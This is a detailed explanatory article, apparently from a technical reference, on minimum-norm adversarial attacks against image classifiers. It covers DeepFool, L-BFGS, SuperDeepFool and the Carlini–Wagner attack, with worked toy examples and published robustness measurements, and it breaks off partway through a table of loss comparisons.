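# Minimum-norm adversarial attacks, from DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner to attack ensembles

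## What a minimum-norm attack measures

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. For instance, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) added a faint pattern to a photograph that a network had classified as a whale, and the network then classified it as a turtle. A minimum-norm attack is an algorithm that searches for the smallest change that has this effect. The size of that change serves as a measure of how robust the model is at that input, with a larger change indicating greater robustness. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and most experiments use MNIST (handwritten digits in ten classes), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

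### From pixels to a margin

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, a colour image has three values per pixel, and by convention every value lies between 0 and 1. The classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and its decision is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the decision depends only on the logits.

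Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat a logit of 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and −2 for "truck". The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, here 0.5. The model classifies the picture correctly when the margin is positive and misclassifies it when the margin is negative. When the margin is zero, the correct class ties with another for the highest logit. The inputs at which any two classes tie for the highest logit make up the decision boundary. A picture's minimal adversarial distance is its distance from the nearest point where the correct class loses its lead, or zero if the model already misclassifies the picture.

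To lower the margin, an attack uses the gradient with respect to the input to find which pixels matter. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the margin, or another function of the logits, changes as that value rises. Training also uses gradients, but it changes the weights and keeps the images fixed. One forward pass produces the logits, and one backward pass produces the gradient. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts each pass as a query and measures an attack's computation in queries.

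Computing a gradient this way requires knowing the network's architecture and all its parameters, so these attacks are white-box. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) argued that assuming this access is conservative but realistic, because an attacker who can only send inputs to a model can train a substitute on its outputs, attack the substitute, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. The assumption always holds for people testing their own models, since they have the weights.

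### Measuring the size of a change

Which perturbation is smallest depends on how size is measured. The literature uses four measures, written ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For p of 1 or more, the ℓp norm raises the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root; ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows. ℓ0 counts the nonzero entries. For the vector (0.3, −0.4, 0), ℓ0 is 2, ℓ1 is 0.7, ℓ2 is 0.5 and ℓ∞ is 0.4.

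| Norm | What it measures | Size of (0.3, −0.4, 0) | Dual norm, and its value for the same vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values change | 2 | none |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | ℓ∞: 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | ℓ2: 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | ℓ1: 0.7 |

ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a vector doesn't change its ℓ0 size. Papers also differ in what they count with it. Carlini and Wagner counted pixels, so changing all three colour values of one pixel counts as 1. They also said that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and declined to say which was best.

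A toy classifier illustrates the table's last column. It takes three input values and has the margin 0.3x₁ − 0.4x₂ + 0.28, so its weights are the vector in the table. At the input (0.5, 0.9, 0.2), the margin is 0.07. How far a perturbation of size ε can lower the margin depends on the norm. If ε limits the ℓ∞ size, the attacker can lower the first value by ε and raise the second by ε, which reduces the margin by 0.7ε. If ε limits the ℓ1 size, the best attack changes only the second value, whose weight is largest in magnitude, and reduces the margin by 0.4ε. If ε limits the ℓ2 size, the best attack moves directly against the weight vector and reduces the margin by 0.5ε.

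The factor in each case is the size of the weight vector in another norm, ℓq, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. This is the dual norm. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the rule from Hölder's inequality and obtains the distance from an input x to a linear decision boundary:

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q

where w holds the weights and b is the constant. For the toy classifier that gives 0.07/0.7 = 0.1 in ℓ∞, 0.14 in ℓ2 and 0.175 in ℓ1.

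The formula ignores the box constraint, the requirement that every value stay between 0 and 1. In ℓ1 the smallest change was to raise the second value by 0.175, but that value is already 0.9 and can rise by only 0.1. The attacker must raise it to 1 and make up the rest by changing the first value, which increases the ℓ1 distance from 0.175 to 0.2.

A neural network is not linear, so the formula is only an estimate, which works close to a given input when the gradient of the margin replaces w. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) estimates the distance to the boundary this way, dividing the margin by the dual norm of its gradient.

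Dual norms also help explain why such small changes are enough. Zhao points out that many tiny changes add up in high dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a linear score gave each value a weight of magnitude 0.01, changing one value by 8/255 would shift the score by about 0.0003, but changing every value by that amount in the harmful direction would shift it by nearly 1.

### Two ways to pose the problem

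Write δ for the perturbation, m for the margin and d for the number of values in the input. The minimum-norm problem is to

minimise ‖δ‖p subject to m(x + δ) < 0 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

The fixed-budget problem starts from a size ε chosen in advance, and is to

find any δ with m(x + δ) < 0, ‖δ‖p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

(Some papers use ≤ 0, which counts a tie as a success, but this makes no practical difference.) Cinà and colleagues treat fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks as different ways of settling one trade-off, between making the misclassification as clear as possible and keeping the perturbation as small as possible. A fixed-budget attack caps the perturbation's size and maximizes the error within that cap, while a minimum-norm attack minimizes the size and requires only that the input be misclassified.

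Both problems as written are untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, such as "truck". The nearest adversarial example overall is the nearest one across all possible targets, so one can solve the untargeted problem by running a targeted attack once per wrong class and keeping the closest result. Carlini and Wagner regarded this method as slower but often more accurate.

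The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), the main attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). PGD starts at the input or at a random point within the budget and takes a small step that raises the classification loss. In the ℓ∞ version, each step moves every input value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If a step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves the point to the nearest permitted one before taking the next step. Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for defence, in adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns.

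### The L-BFGS attack

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed the targeted minimum-norm problem of finding the image x′ closest to x, in squared ℓ2 distance, that the network assigns to a chosen class t. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits them with the first attack on deep image classifiers.

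The awkward part is the constraint. A network either assigns x′ to class t or it does not, and a yes-or-no condition has no slope for an optimiser to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore dropped it and added a penalty to the objective. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner, they solved

minimise c·‖x − x′‖₂² + loss(x′, t) subject to x′ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ,

where the loss is small when the network favours class t; cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to t, is the usual choice. The optimiser was L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients, in a version that respects the box constraint.

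The result depends on the penalty weight c, which here multiplies the distance. A small c penalises distance only lightly, so the optimiser returns a picture that the network firmly assigns to t but that lies far from the original. A large c keeps x′ so close to x that the label never changes. The attack therefore solves the whole problem repeatedly for different values of c, chosen by bisection or another line search, and keeps the closest picture that succeeds.

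*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) lists among the findings of Szegedy and colleagues that their method reliably found adversarial examples, that people could not tell some of the ImageNet examples from the originals, and that the same altered picture often fooled networks with other architectures or other training data. Training on such examples also seemed to help, but the optimisation took too much computation to be practical inside the training loop at the time. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the attack on a laptop and measured more than 50 seconds per picture for one CIFAR-10 network.

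### One run for every budget

A minimum-norm attack returns one distance per input, from which we can compute robust accuracy at any perturbation budget ε. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε, which is the share whose minimal adversarial distance exceeds ε. Suppose five images have ℓ∞ distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, where 0 means that the model misclassifies the unaltered image. Robust accuracy is then 80% at ε = 0, 60% at 0.015, 40% at 8/255 and zero from 0.09 upwards. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve, which starts at the ordinary accuracy on unaltered inputs.

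PGD needs a separate run for each point on the curve, so twenty points take about twenty runs. A run at 8/255 shows only whether the attack found a misclassification within that budget. A failure leaves open whether the attack would succeed at 9/255, and a success reveals little about smaller budgets, because PGD keeps raising the loss without trying to reduce the distance from the original image. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, and Pintor and colleagues both give this need for repeated runs as a main reason to prefer minimum-norm attacks for evaluation.

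Published results tend to report accuracy at a single perturbation budget, although two models' curves of accuracy against budget can cross. The usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images and 75.28% under attack at ℓ∞ 8/255.

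### Why an attack can only overstate robustness

That 75.28% is an upper bound. If an attack changes the decision with a perturbation of size 0.3, the smallest perturbation that does so cannot be larger than 0.3, but it may be much smaller. Attacks therefore give only upper bounds on the minimal adversarial distance, however long they run. Overestimating these distances makes the robustness curve too high. This is why *RobustBench* (2020) calls its figures upper bounds on the true robust accuracy and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks that lower them.

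A lower bound on the distance requires a proof, which Zhao calls a certificate. It guarantees that no perturbation within a given radius changes the decision, but that radius is often much smaller than the true distance. Computing the distance exactly is NP-hard in general, and exact methods are too slow for large networks. In practice, most evidence therefore comes from attacks, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high robustness score may mean a strong defence or just a weak attack.

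Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used three attacks on one small MNIST network and measured the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation relative to that of the image. Their own attack, DeepFool, gave 0.20, L-BFGS gave 0.25, and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, gave 1.0. Someone who saw only the last number would think the network five times as robust as DeepFool showed it to be. The comparison puts the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage, because its inventors designed it for speed and for the ℓ∞ norm, and here it used one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. But the network was the same each time, and even 0.20 is only the tightest of the three upper bounds on the true average minimum.

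An attack can also fail because of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist nearby but the model's gradients don help the attack find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that cause masking by design, such as by adding randomness or steps that have no derivative. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined a more recent defence and found a loss surface with so many spikes and local minima that plain gradient descent was unlikely to find adversarial examples. Two existing tests for masking would have given strong evidence that the defence's original evaluation was untrustworthy.

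Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested how common such overstatement was. They combined four attacks into a fixed suite called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of them from recent leading conferences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but two classifiers, and lower by more than 10% for 13 of them. Some of those papers had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences.

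## How DeepFool steps to the boundary of a linear approximation

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image straight to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats both steps until the label changes. It has no penalty weight, whereas the L-BFGS attack solves a full optimisation problem for every penalty weight it tries.

### Projection onto a hyperplane

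Take a classifier with two classes that decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. Its boundary is the hyperplane where f = 0, and a perturbation r reaches it from x if w·r = −f(x). Only the part of r that lies along w changes f. Any part at right angles to w makes the perturbation longer and brings the boundary no nearer, so the smallest perturbation is a multiple of w, and the condition fixes the multiple:

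r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂².

This step projects x orthogonally onto the hyperplane. The toy classifier has weights (0.3, −0.4, 0) and a margin of 0.07 at (0.5, 0.9, 0.2), so the perturbation is (−0.084, 0.112, 0).

### Linearise, project, repeat

In a network, f curves. At the current point xᵢ, DeepFool replaces f by its tangent, f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r, and applies the same formula with the gradient in place of w:

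rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².

DeepFool adds the step rᵢ to the image and checks the label. If the label is unchanged, it computes a new gradient at the new point and steps again. The final perturbation is the sum of the steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three iterations were usually enough.

With a single input value, DeepFool's step is Newton's method for finding a root, xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ)/f′(xᵢ). An image has hundreds or thousands of values, so infinitely many steps satisfy the single linearised equation. DeepFool takes the shortest one, and this variant of Newton's method is known as the normal flow method. It is also gradient descent with a step size that the formula recalculates at each iteration, so there is no step size to tune.

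Newton's method can approach a root without crossing it. Suppose f(x) = x² − 2 and the image is the single number 2. The steps lead to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, approaching √2 from above, so f stays positive. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total perturbation by 1.02. In this example, the change goes from −0.586 to −0.598, which gives 1.402, on the other side of the root.

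*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) proves that, with two classes, DeepFool always reaches a boundary if the gradient changes slowly enough and never becomes too small, and if some boundary point is close enough to the start. The proof does not establish that DeepFool reaches the nearest boundary point.

### Choosing among several classes

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival. Let c be the class that the network assigns to the original image. For every other class k, the estimate is the logit gap divided by the norm of the gradient difference:

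distance to k ≈ |fₖ(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ)| / ‖∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f_c(xᵢ)‖₂.

DeepFool projects the current point onto the boundary with the smallest estimated distance, then recomputes all the estimates at the new point. If the classifier is linear, the region of class c is a polyhedron, and the rule gives the exact distance to its nearest face.

The second-ranked class need not be the nearest. In the picture with logits of 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and −2 for "truck", the gap to "dog" is 0.5 and the gap to "truck" is 6.1. Suppose that the cat and dog logits respond to the pixels in much the same way, so that their gradients mostly cancel and the difference between them has norm 0.5, while the difference between the cat and truck gradients has norm 10. Dividing each gap by the corresponding norm gives estimated distances of 1.0 for "dog" and 0.61 for "truck", so DeepFool steps toward "truck". This rule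 requires a gradient for every class at every step, which takes little computation for ten classes but a lot for a thousand.

For other norms, the dual norm ℓq replaces ℓ2 in the denominator. If w is the gradient difference for the chosen class, the step becomes

r = (|fₖ − f_c| / ‖w‖q^q) · |w|^(q−1) · sign(w),

where the power and the sign apply to each entry separately. Setting q = 2 recovers the projection. For ℓ∞, q is 1, and every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, the gap divided by ‖w‖₁. In the toy classifier that gives (−0.1, 0.1, 0).

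### One step on an ellipse

An example with a curved boundary shows where the linear approximation is inaccurate. Suppose a class occupies the inside of the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4, and let f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, which is negative inside. The inputs are points in a plane, so the attack doesn't have to keep them within a pixel range.

At the starting point (1, 0.5), f is −2 and the gradient, (2x₁, 8x₂), is (2, 4), with squared length 20. The step is 2/20 times the gradient, or (0.2, 0.4), which leads to (1.2, 0.9). There f is 0.68, so the point is outside the boundary and DeepFool stops after one step. The perturbation has length 0.447, or 0.456 after the 2% overshoot. The nearest boundary point is near (1.11, 0.83), at a distance of about 0.350, so even before the overshoot the perturbation is 28% longer than the minimum.

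Most of this excess comes from overshooting the boundary. DeepFool computes its step as if f kept rising at its initial rate, but f gets steeper on the way out and reaches zero sooner. Along the line DeepFool took, the boundary lies at 0.353, and searching back along that line would have removed nearly all of the error. DeepFool also moved in a slightly wrong direction, along (1, 2), while the shortest route runs almost exactly along (1, 3), about 8 degrees away.

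### The original measurements

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and L-BFGS on six networks. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation relative to the image, with the time per image in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
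| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not reported |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not reported |

The DeepFool paper timed attacks on ImageNet networks on a graphics card and the other attacks on a laptop. L-BFGS found perturbations nearly as small as DeepFool's, within 5% on one CIFAR-10 network, but took at least 30 times as long. The fast gradient sign method was four to ten times faster than DeepFool, but its perturbations on GoogLeNet were about 25 times as large. DeepFool changed GoogLeNet's labels with perturbations whose norm averaged about 1/500 of the image's.

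Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also ran the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool on the four smaller networks, and the gap between it and the fast gradient sign method narrowed. The relative perturbation sizes on the MNIST LeNet were 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for the fast gradient sign method. On the CIFAR-10 LeNet, they were 0.015 and 0.028.

DeepFool's inventors acknowledged that the method is greedy and might not find the smallest perturbation, though they believed it came near.

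### Stopping at the first crossing

Croce and Hein identified three weaknesses in DeepFool that their FAB attack corrects. DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point, however far beyond the boundary that point lies. Each step takes the shortest path from the current point to the approximated boundary, without any adjustment to stay close to the original image. DeepFool also ignores the valid pixel range when it computes the projection, and only clips the pixels afterwards.

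In the toy classifier, the ℓ2 projection from (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) raises the second value to 1.012, which clipping cuts to 1. This leaves a margin of 0.0048 instead of zero, and the label does not change even with the 2% overshoot. A projection that accounted for the pixel range would have reached the boundary in one step by lowering the first value by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1.

In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) showed how much this matters in practice. They ran DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and their own attack, DDN, and for each image kept the smallest perturbation that any of the three found. The table compares DeepFool alone with this combined result. Robust accuracy is measured at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.5 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

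| Network | Median distance: DeepFool | Median distance: combined | Robust accuracy: DeepFool | Robust accuracy: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 2.29 | 1.39 | 81.8% | 40.8% |
| MNIST, trained with PGD | 5.29 | 1.83 | 93.1% | 67.3% |
| MNIST, trained with DDN | 4.18 | 2.55 | 92.7% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.42 | 0.12 | 38.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with PGD | 0.96 | 0.58 | 64.7% | 56.1% |
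| CIFAR-10, trained with DDN | 1.12 | 0.82 | 69.9% | 67.6% |

The two PGD-trained networks came from Mądry and colleagues. On MNIST, DeepFool alone would have ranked the PGD-trained network slightly ahead of the DDN-trained one, 93.1% to 92.7%, but the combined attacks put it 20 points behind. No single correction factor would fix this, because DeepFool's median ranged from 1.4 to 3.5 times the combined attacks' median. The ratio was larger for the PGD-trained network than for the undefended one on MNIST, but smaller on CIFAR-10.

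DeepFool sometimes performs well. On an undefended ImageNet network, Rony and colleagues measured a median perturbation norm of 0.27 for DeepFool, 0.32 for DDN, and 0.40 for a Carlini–Wagner attack that used about 500 times as many gradients as DeepFool. But DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images, and its mean was slightly higher than DDN's. It did worse in Croce and Hein's broader comparison, which covered six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five ℓ2 budgets each. Robust accuracy under DeepFool was on average 20.7 points higher than under the best attack, and 91.4 points higher in the worst case.

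Cinà and colleagues scored attacks on a scale where an attack gets 100% if, for every image and network, it matches the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found. For ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, DeepFool scored 40.6% in the Foolbox library and 32.3% in the ART library, compared with 92.9% for DDN. The two versions of DeepFool scored differently, so part of its low score may come from the code rather than the algorithm. The Foolbox version took 21 seconds, compared with 278 for DDN.

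A single-step fast gradient attack scored 37.9% in the same test, almost as high as DeepFool. Cinà and colleagues searched for the best step size for each image, whereas the 2015 comparison used one step size for all images. This suggests that much of DeepFool's original lead over the fast gradient sign method came from adjusting the perturbation's length to each image, and less of it from finding a better direction.

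### SuperDeepFool

One of DeepFool's inventors helped to repair it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues started from two properties of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation: it ends on the boundary, and it meets the boundary at a right angle. (Both hold where the boundary is smooth and the pixel range does not get in the way.)

To test the first property, they gradually shrank DeepFool's perturbations for a CIFAR-10 network. A minimal perturbation should stop working as soon as it shrinks, but the share that still fooled the network fell sharply only at about 90% of the original length. To test the second, they measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point, which should be 1. It was 0.89 on a small LeNet, but only 0.14 on a ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a Wide ResNet. A cosine of 0.14 means an angle of about 82 degrees, so the perturbation on the ResNet-18 was nearly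 parallel to the boundary.

SuperDeepFool adds one projection. It runs ordinary DeepFool until the label changes, at a point x̃, and computes w, the gradient of the new class's logit minus that of the original class's logit, at x̃. It then keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along w:

x = x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖₂²) w,

where x₀ is the original image. If x has fallen back into the original class, the attack runs DeepFool again from x and projects again. Once x is misclassified, a line search between x₀ and x finds where the label changes.

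On the ellipse, DeepFool's perturbation was (0.2, 0.4), and the gradient at (1.2, 0.9) is (2.4, 7.2). Projecting the perturbation onto the gradient gives (0.14, 0.42), whose length of 0.443 is only slightly less than the original 0.447. But the new perturbation points along (1, 3), and a line search in that direction reduces the distance to 0.350, which matches the true minimum to three decimal places.

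Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried other ratios of DeepFool steps to projections. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool alone gave a median distance of 0.15. Projecting once after every DeepFool step gave 0.13, and projecting three times after every step gave 0.14. Running DeepFool until the label changed and then projecting once gave 0.10. They suspect that repeated projections undo some of the progress towards the boundary.

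They then compared this best version with DeepFool and five other minimum-norm attacks. The table gives median ℓ2 distances, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | Smallest median among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MNIST network | 5.31 (43) | 1.37 (52) | 1.26 (1,000) |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) | 0.10 (100) |
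| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) | 0.10 (100) |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) | 0.81 (900) |

The distances shrank by 41% to 74% with less than twice DeepFool's computation. On the MNIST network, another attack, ALMA, found smaller perturbations but needed about 20 times as many gradients.

In a separate experiment, adding only a line search to plain DeepFool shortened its perturbations by 15% to 19% on four CIFAR-10 networks. On the undefended network, the distance fell from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool reached 0.09. Stepping in the wrong direction added more to the distance on that network than overshooting, which was the main error on the ellipse.

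The better measurements also change conclusions about network design. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Pooling raised the median distance from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 when measured with SuperDeepFool. Pooling still seemed to help, but DeepFool greatly overestimated the effect.

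Some of the objections to DeepFool also apply to SuperDeepFool. It still clips pixels afterwards instead of building their range into the projection. The SuperDeepFool paper proves convergence results for the DeepFool step and the projection separately, but not for the two in alternation, and it warns that gradient masking can make the attack fail. The attack was designed for untargeted ℓ2 use, although an ℓ∞ version found smaller perturbations than DeepFool in a small test on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a median size of 0.019 against 0.031.

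### DeepFool as a measuring tool

DeepFool's speed made it popular for studies that need distances for many images or many versions of a network. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used it to track networks during training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures. After every pass through the training data, they averaged the DeepFool distances of 1,000 random images. The average jumped after the first pass, then gradually fell while test accuracy was still improving. Adversarial training greatly reduced the decline.

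Mickisch and colleagues assumed that DeepFool's distance equals the true distance. But DeepFool's error varies so much between networks that it may also change during training, which could explain some of the decline they measured. It could also explain some of the contrast with adversarial training. Repeating the measurements with a stronger attack would show whether it does.

The same doubt applies to recent work that uses DeepFool to compare defences. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses it as the worst-case measure to compare a defence modelled on connections between retinal cells with JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and adversarial training. *QShield* (2026), on a defence built from quantum circuits, calls DeepFool a valuable tool for measuring a classifier's minimum vulnerability. Scionis and colleagues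 instead measure robustness with a pool of minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest distance for each image.

Other uses need only the order of the distances, so an overestimate does little harm if it affects all images about equally. In active learning, a model helps to select which unlabelled examples people should label next. DeepFool Active Learning selects those with the smallest DeepFool distances, on the grounds that a label is most informative where the model is closest to changing its prediction. *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (2025) uses this method as a baseline and describes its second step, which adds the adversarial version of each selected image to the training set under the same label. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) applies the method where some of the labels are wrong. The survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025)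 covers a similar use, in which the images nearest the boundary form a small training set that replaces the full one.

DeepFool can also help undo an attack. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) takes an image that a detector has flagged as adversarial and runs DeepFool on it to recover the correct label. This makes sense if the first attack barely crossed the boundary, because the nearest other class is then likely to be the image's original class.

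DeepFool does not keep pixel values within a valid range, and for data other than photographs this can matter more than the size of the perturbation. *MiniFool* (2025), which concerns data from particle and astroparticle physics, points out that DeepFool and similar attacks can produce negative or physically impossible pixel values. Its attack searches for the most plausible change to the measurements that alters the classification.

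## How the Carlini–Wagner attack trades distance against misclassification

Like the L-BFGS attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of distance and classification loss. Carlini and Wagner changed most of the components, including the loss, the optimiser and the method of keeping pixels within their valid range. They chose each component by experiment. Two years later, Rony and colleagues still described the ℓ2 version as the state of the art.

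### From a constraint to a penalty

Carlini and Wagner replace the yes-or-no condition of misclassification with a function f that is at most zero exactly when the attack has succeeded. Their preferred f uses the logits. For a target class t it is

f(x′) = max(highest logit among the other classes − logit of t, 0).

The function f is the difference between the highest logit and the target's logit, so it is zero once no other class has a higher logit than the target. For the picture with logits of 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and −2 for "truck", f is 0.5 if the target is "dog" and 6.1 if the target is "truck". In an untargeted attack, f is the margin, or zero if the margin is negative.

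The attack then solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

The penalty weight c multiplies the loss, whereas in the L-BFGS attack it multiplied the distance, so a larger c puts more weight on misclassification. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, this loss helps because f stays at zero once the network predicts the target class, which leaves the optimiser only the distance to reduce. The cross-entropy loss in the L-BFGS attack keeps falling as the network assigns the target class a higher probability.

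### An example with one pixel

Suppose the image is a single number, and its margin starts at m and falls by g for each unit of change. The attack minimises

δ² + c·max(m − gδ, 0).

The decision boundary is at δ = m/g. Before the boundary, the slope of this sum is 2δ − cg, which is zero at δ = cg/2. If that point is before the boundary, the optimiser converges there and the label does not change. The attack therefore succeeds only if c is at least 2m/g².

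With m = 2 and g = 4, the boundary is at 0.5, and the optimiser reaches it only if c is at least 0.25. If c is 0.1, the optimiser stops at 0.2, where the margin is still 1.2. For any c of at least 0.25, the minimum is at exactly 0.5, because the penalty is zero beyond the boundary and further change only adds distance.

Multiplying all the model's logits by 5 changes none of its decisions, so the boundary stays at 0.5. But m is now 10 and g is 20, so the threshold for c falls from 0.25 to 0.05. In general, multiplying the logits by any positive factor s divides the threshold by s. A weight of 0.1 therefore fails against the original model but works against the rescaled one, although the two are equally robust.

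The threshold also equals twice the distance to the boundary, divided by g. A robust model tends to have a more distant boundary and logits that respond less to each pixel, and both raise the c that the attack needs. The right c therefore differs between models, and between images on the same model.

### Searching for the penalty weight

In a real network, unlike in the one-pixel example, a c that is too large can do harm. Carlini and Wagner found that with a large c, the first steps of the search follow whichever direction lowers f fastest and ignore the distance, so the search ends at a worse solution. They tested values of c from 0.01 to 1,000,000 with one of their candidate losses. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 1, gave similar distances from 1 to 100, and found larger perturbations above 100.

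Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. In their test, this choice gave a perturbation within 5% of the one from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

In *l2_attack.py*, Carlini (2016) starts c at 0.001 and multiplies it by 10 after every failure. After the first success, the code repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. By default it tries nine values in total. In the one-pixel example with a threshold of 0.25, it would fail at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and succeed at 1. It would then try 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, 0.269 and 0.241, failing at 0.2125 and 0.241. The smallest successful c would be 0.269, close to the threshold. The code also keeps the closest misclassified image from any step of any run, so a failure at the last c doesn't discard an earlier success.

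Each weight gets up to 10,000 optimisation steps, so an image can take up to 90,000 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. Rony and colleagues objected that this search makes evaluation very slow and rules the attack out for adversarial training. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) note in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that users can speed the attack up by fixing c. *Torchattacks* (2020), another software library, describes c as a hyperparameter, a setting the user chooses.

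The one-pixel example suggests that a fixed weight will work on some models and fail on others. Measurements by Cinà and colleagues fit that pattern. The TorchAttacks version of the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, but on only 72.9% for an adversarially trained one. The versions in three other libraries succeeded on at least 99% of images for both networks. The fixed weight may not be the only cause, since the ART library's version succeeded on even fewer images for the adversarially trained network, 61.2%.

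### Choosing the loss

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f, each with three ways of keeping the pixels in range. For each combination they tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 steps per value, on 1,000 random instances. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation, with the success rate in brackets. It comes from an early version of their paper, which defined the losses for untargeted attacks. F is the probability of the correct class, and "hinge" means the loss is zero once another class leads.

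| Loss | tanh variable | Clipped input | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, log F + 1 | 2.03 (100%) | 1.71 (100%) | 1.75 (100%) |
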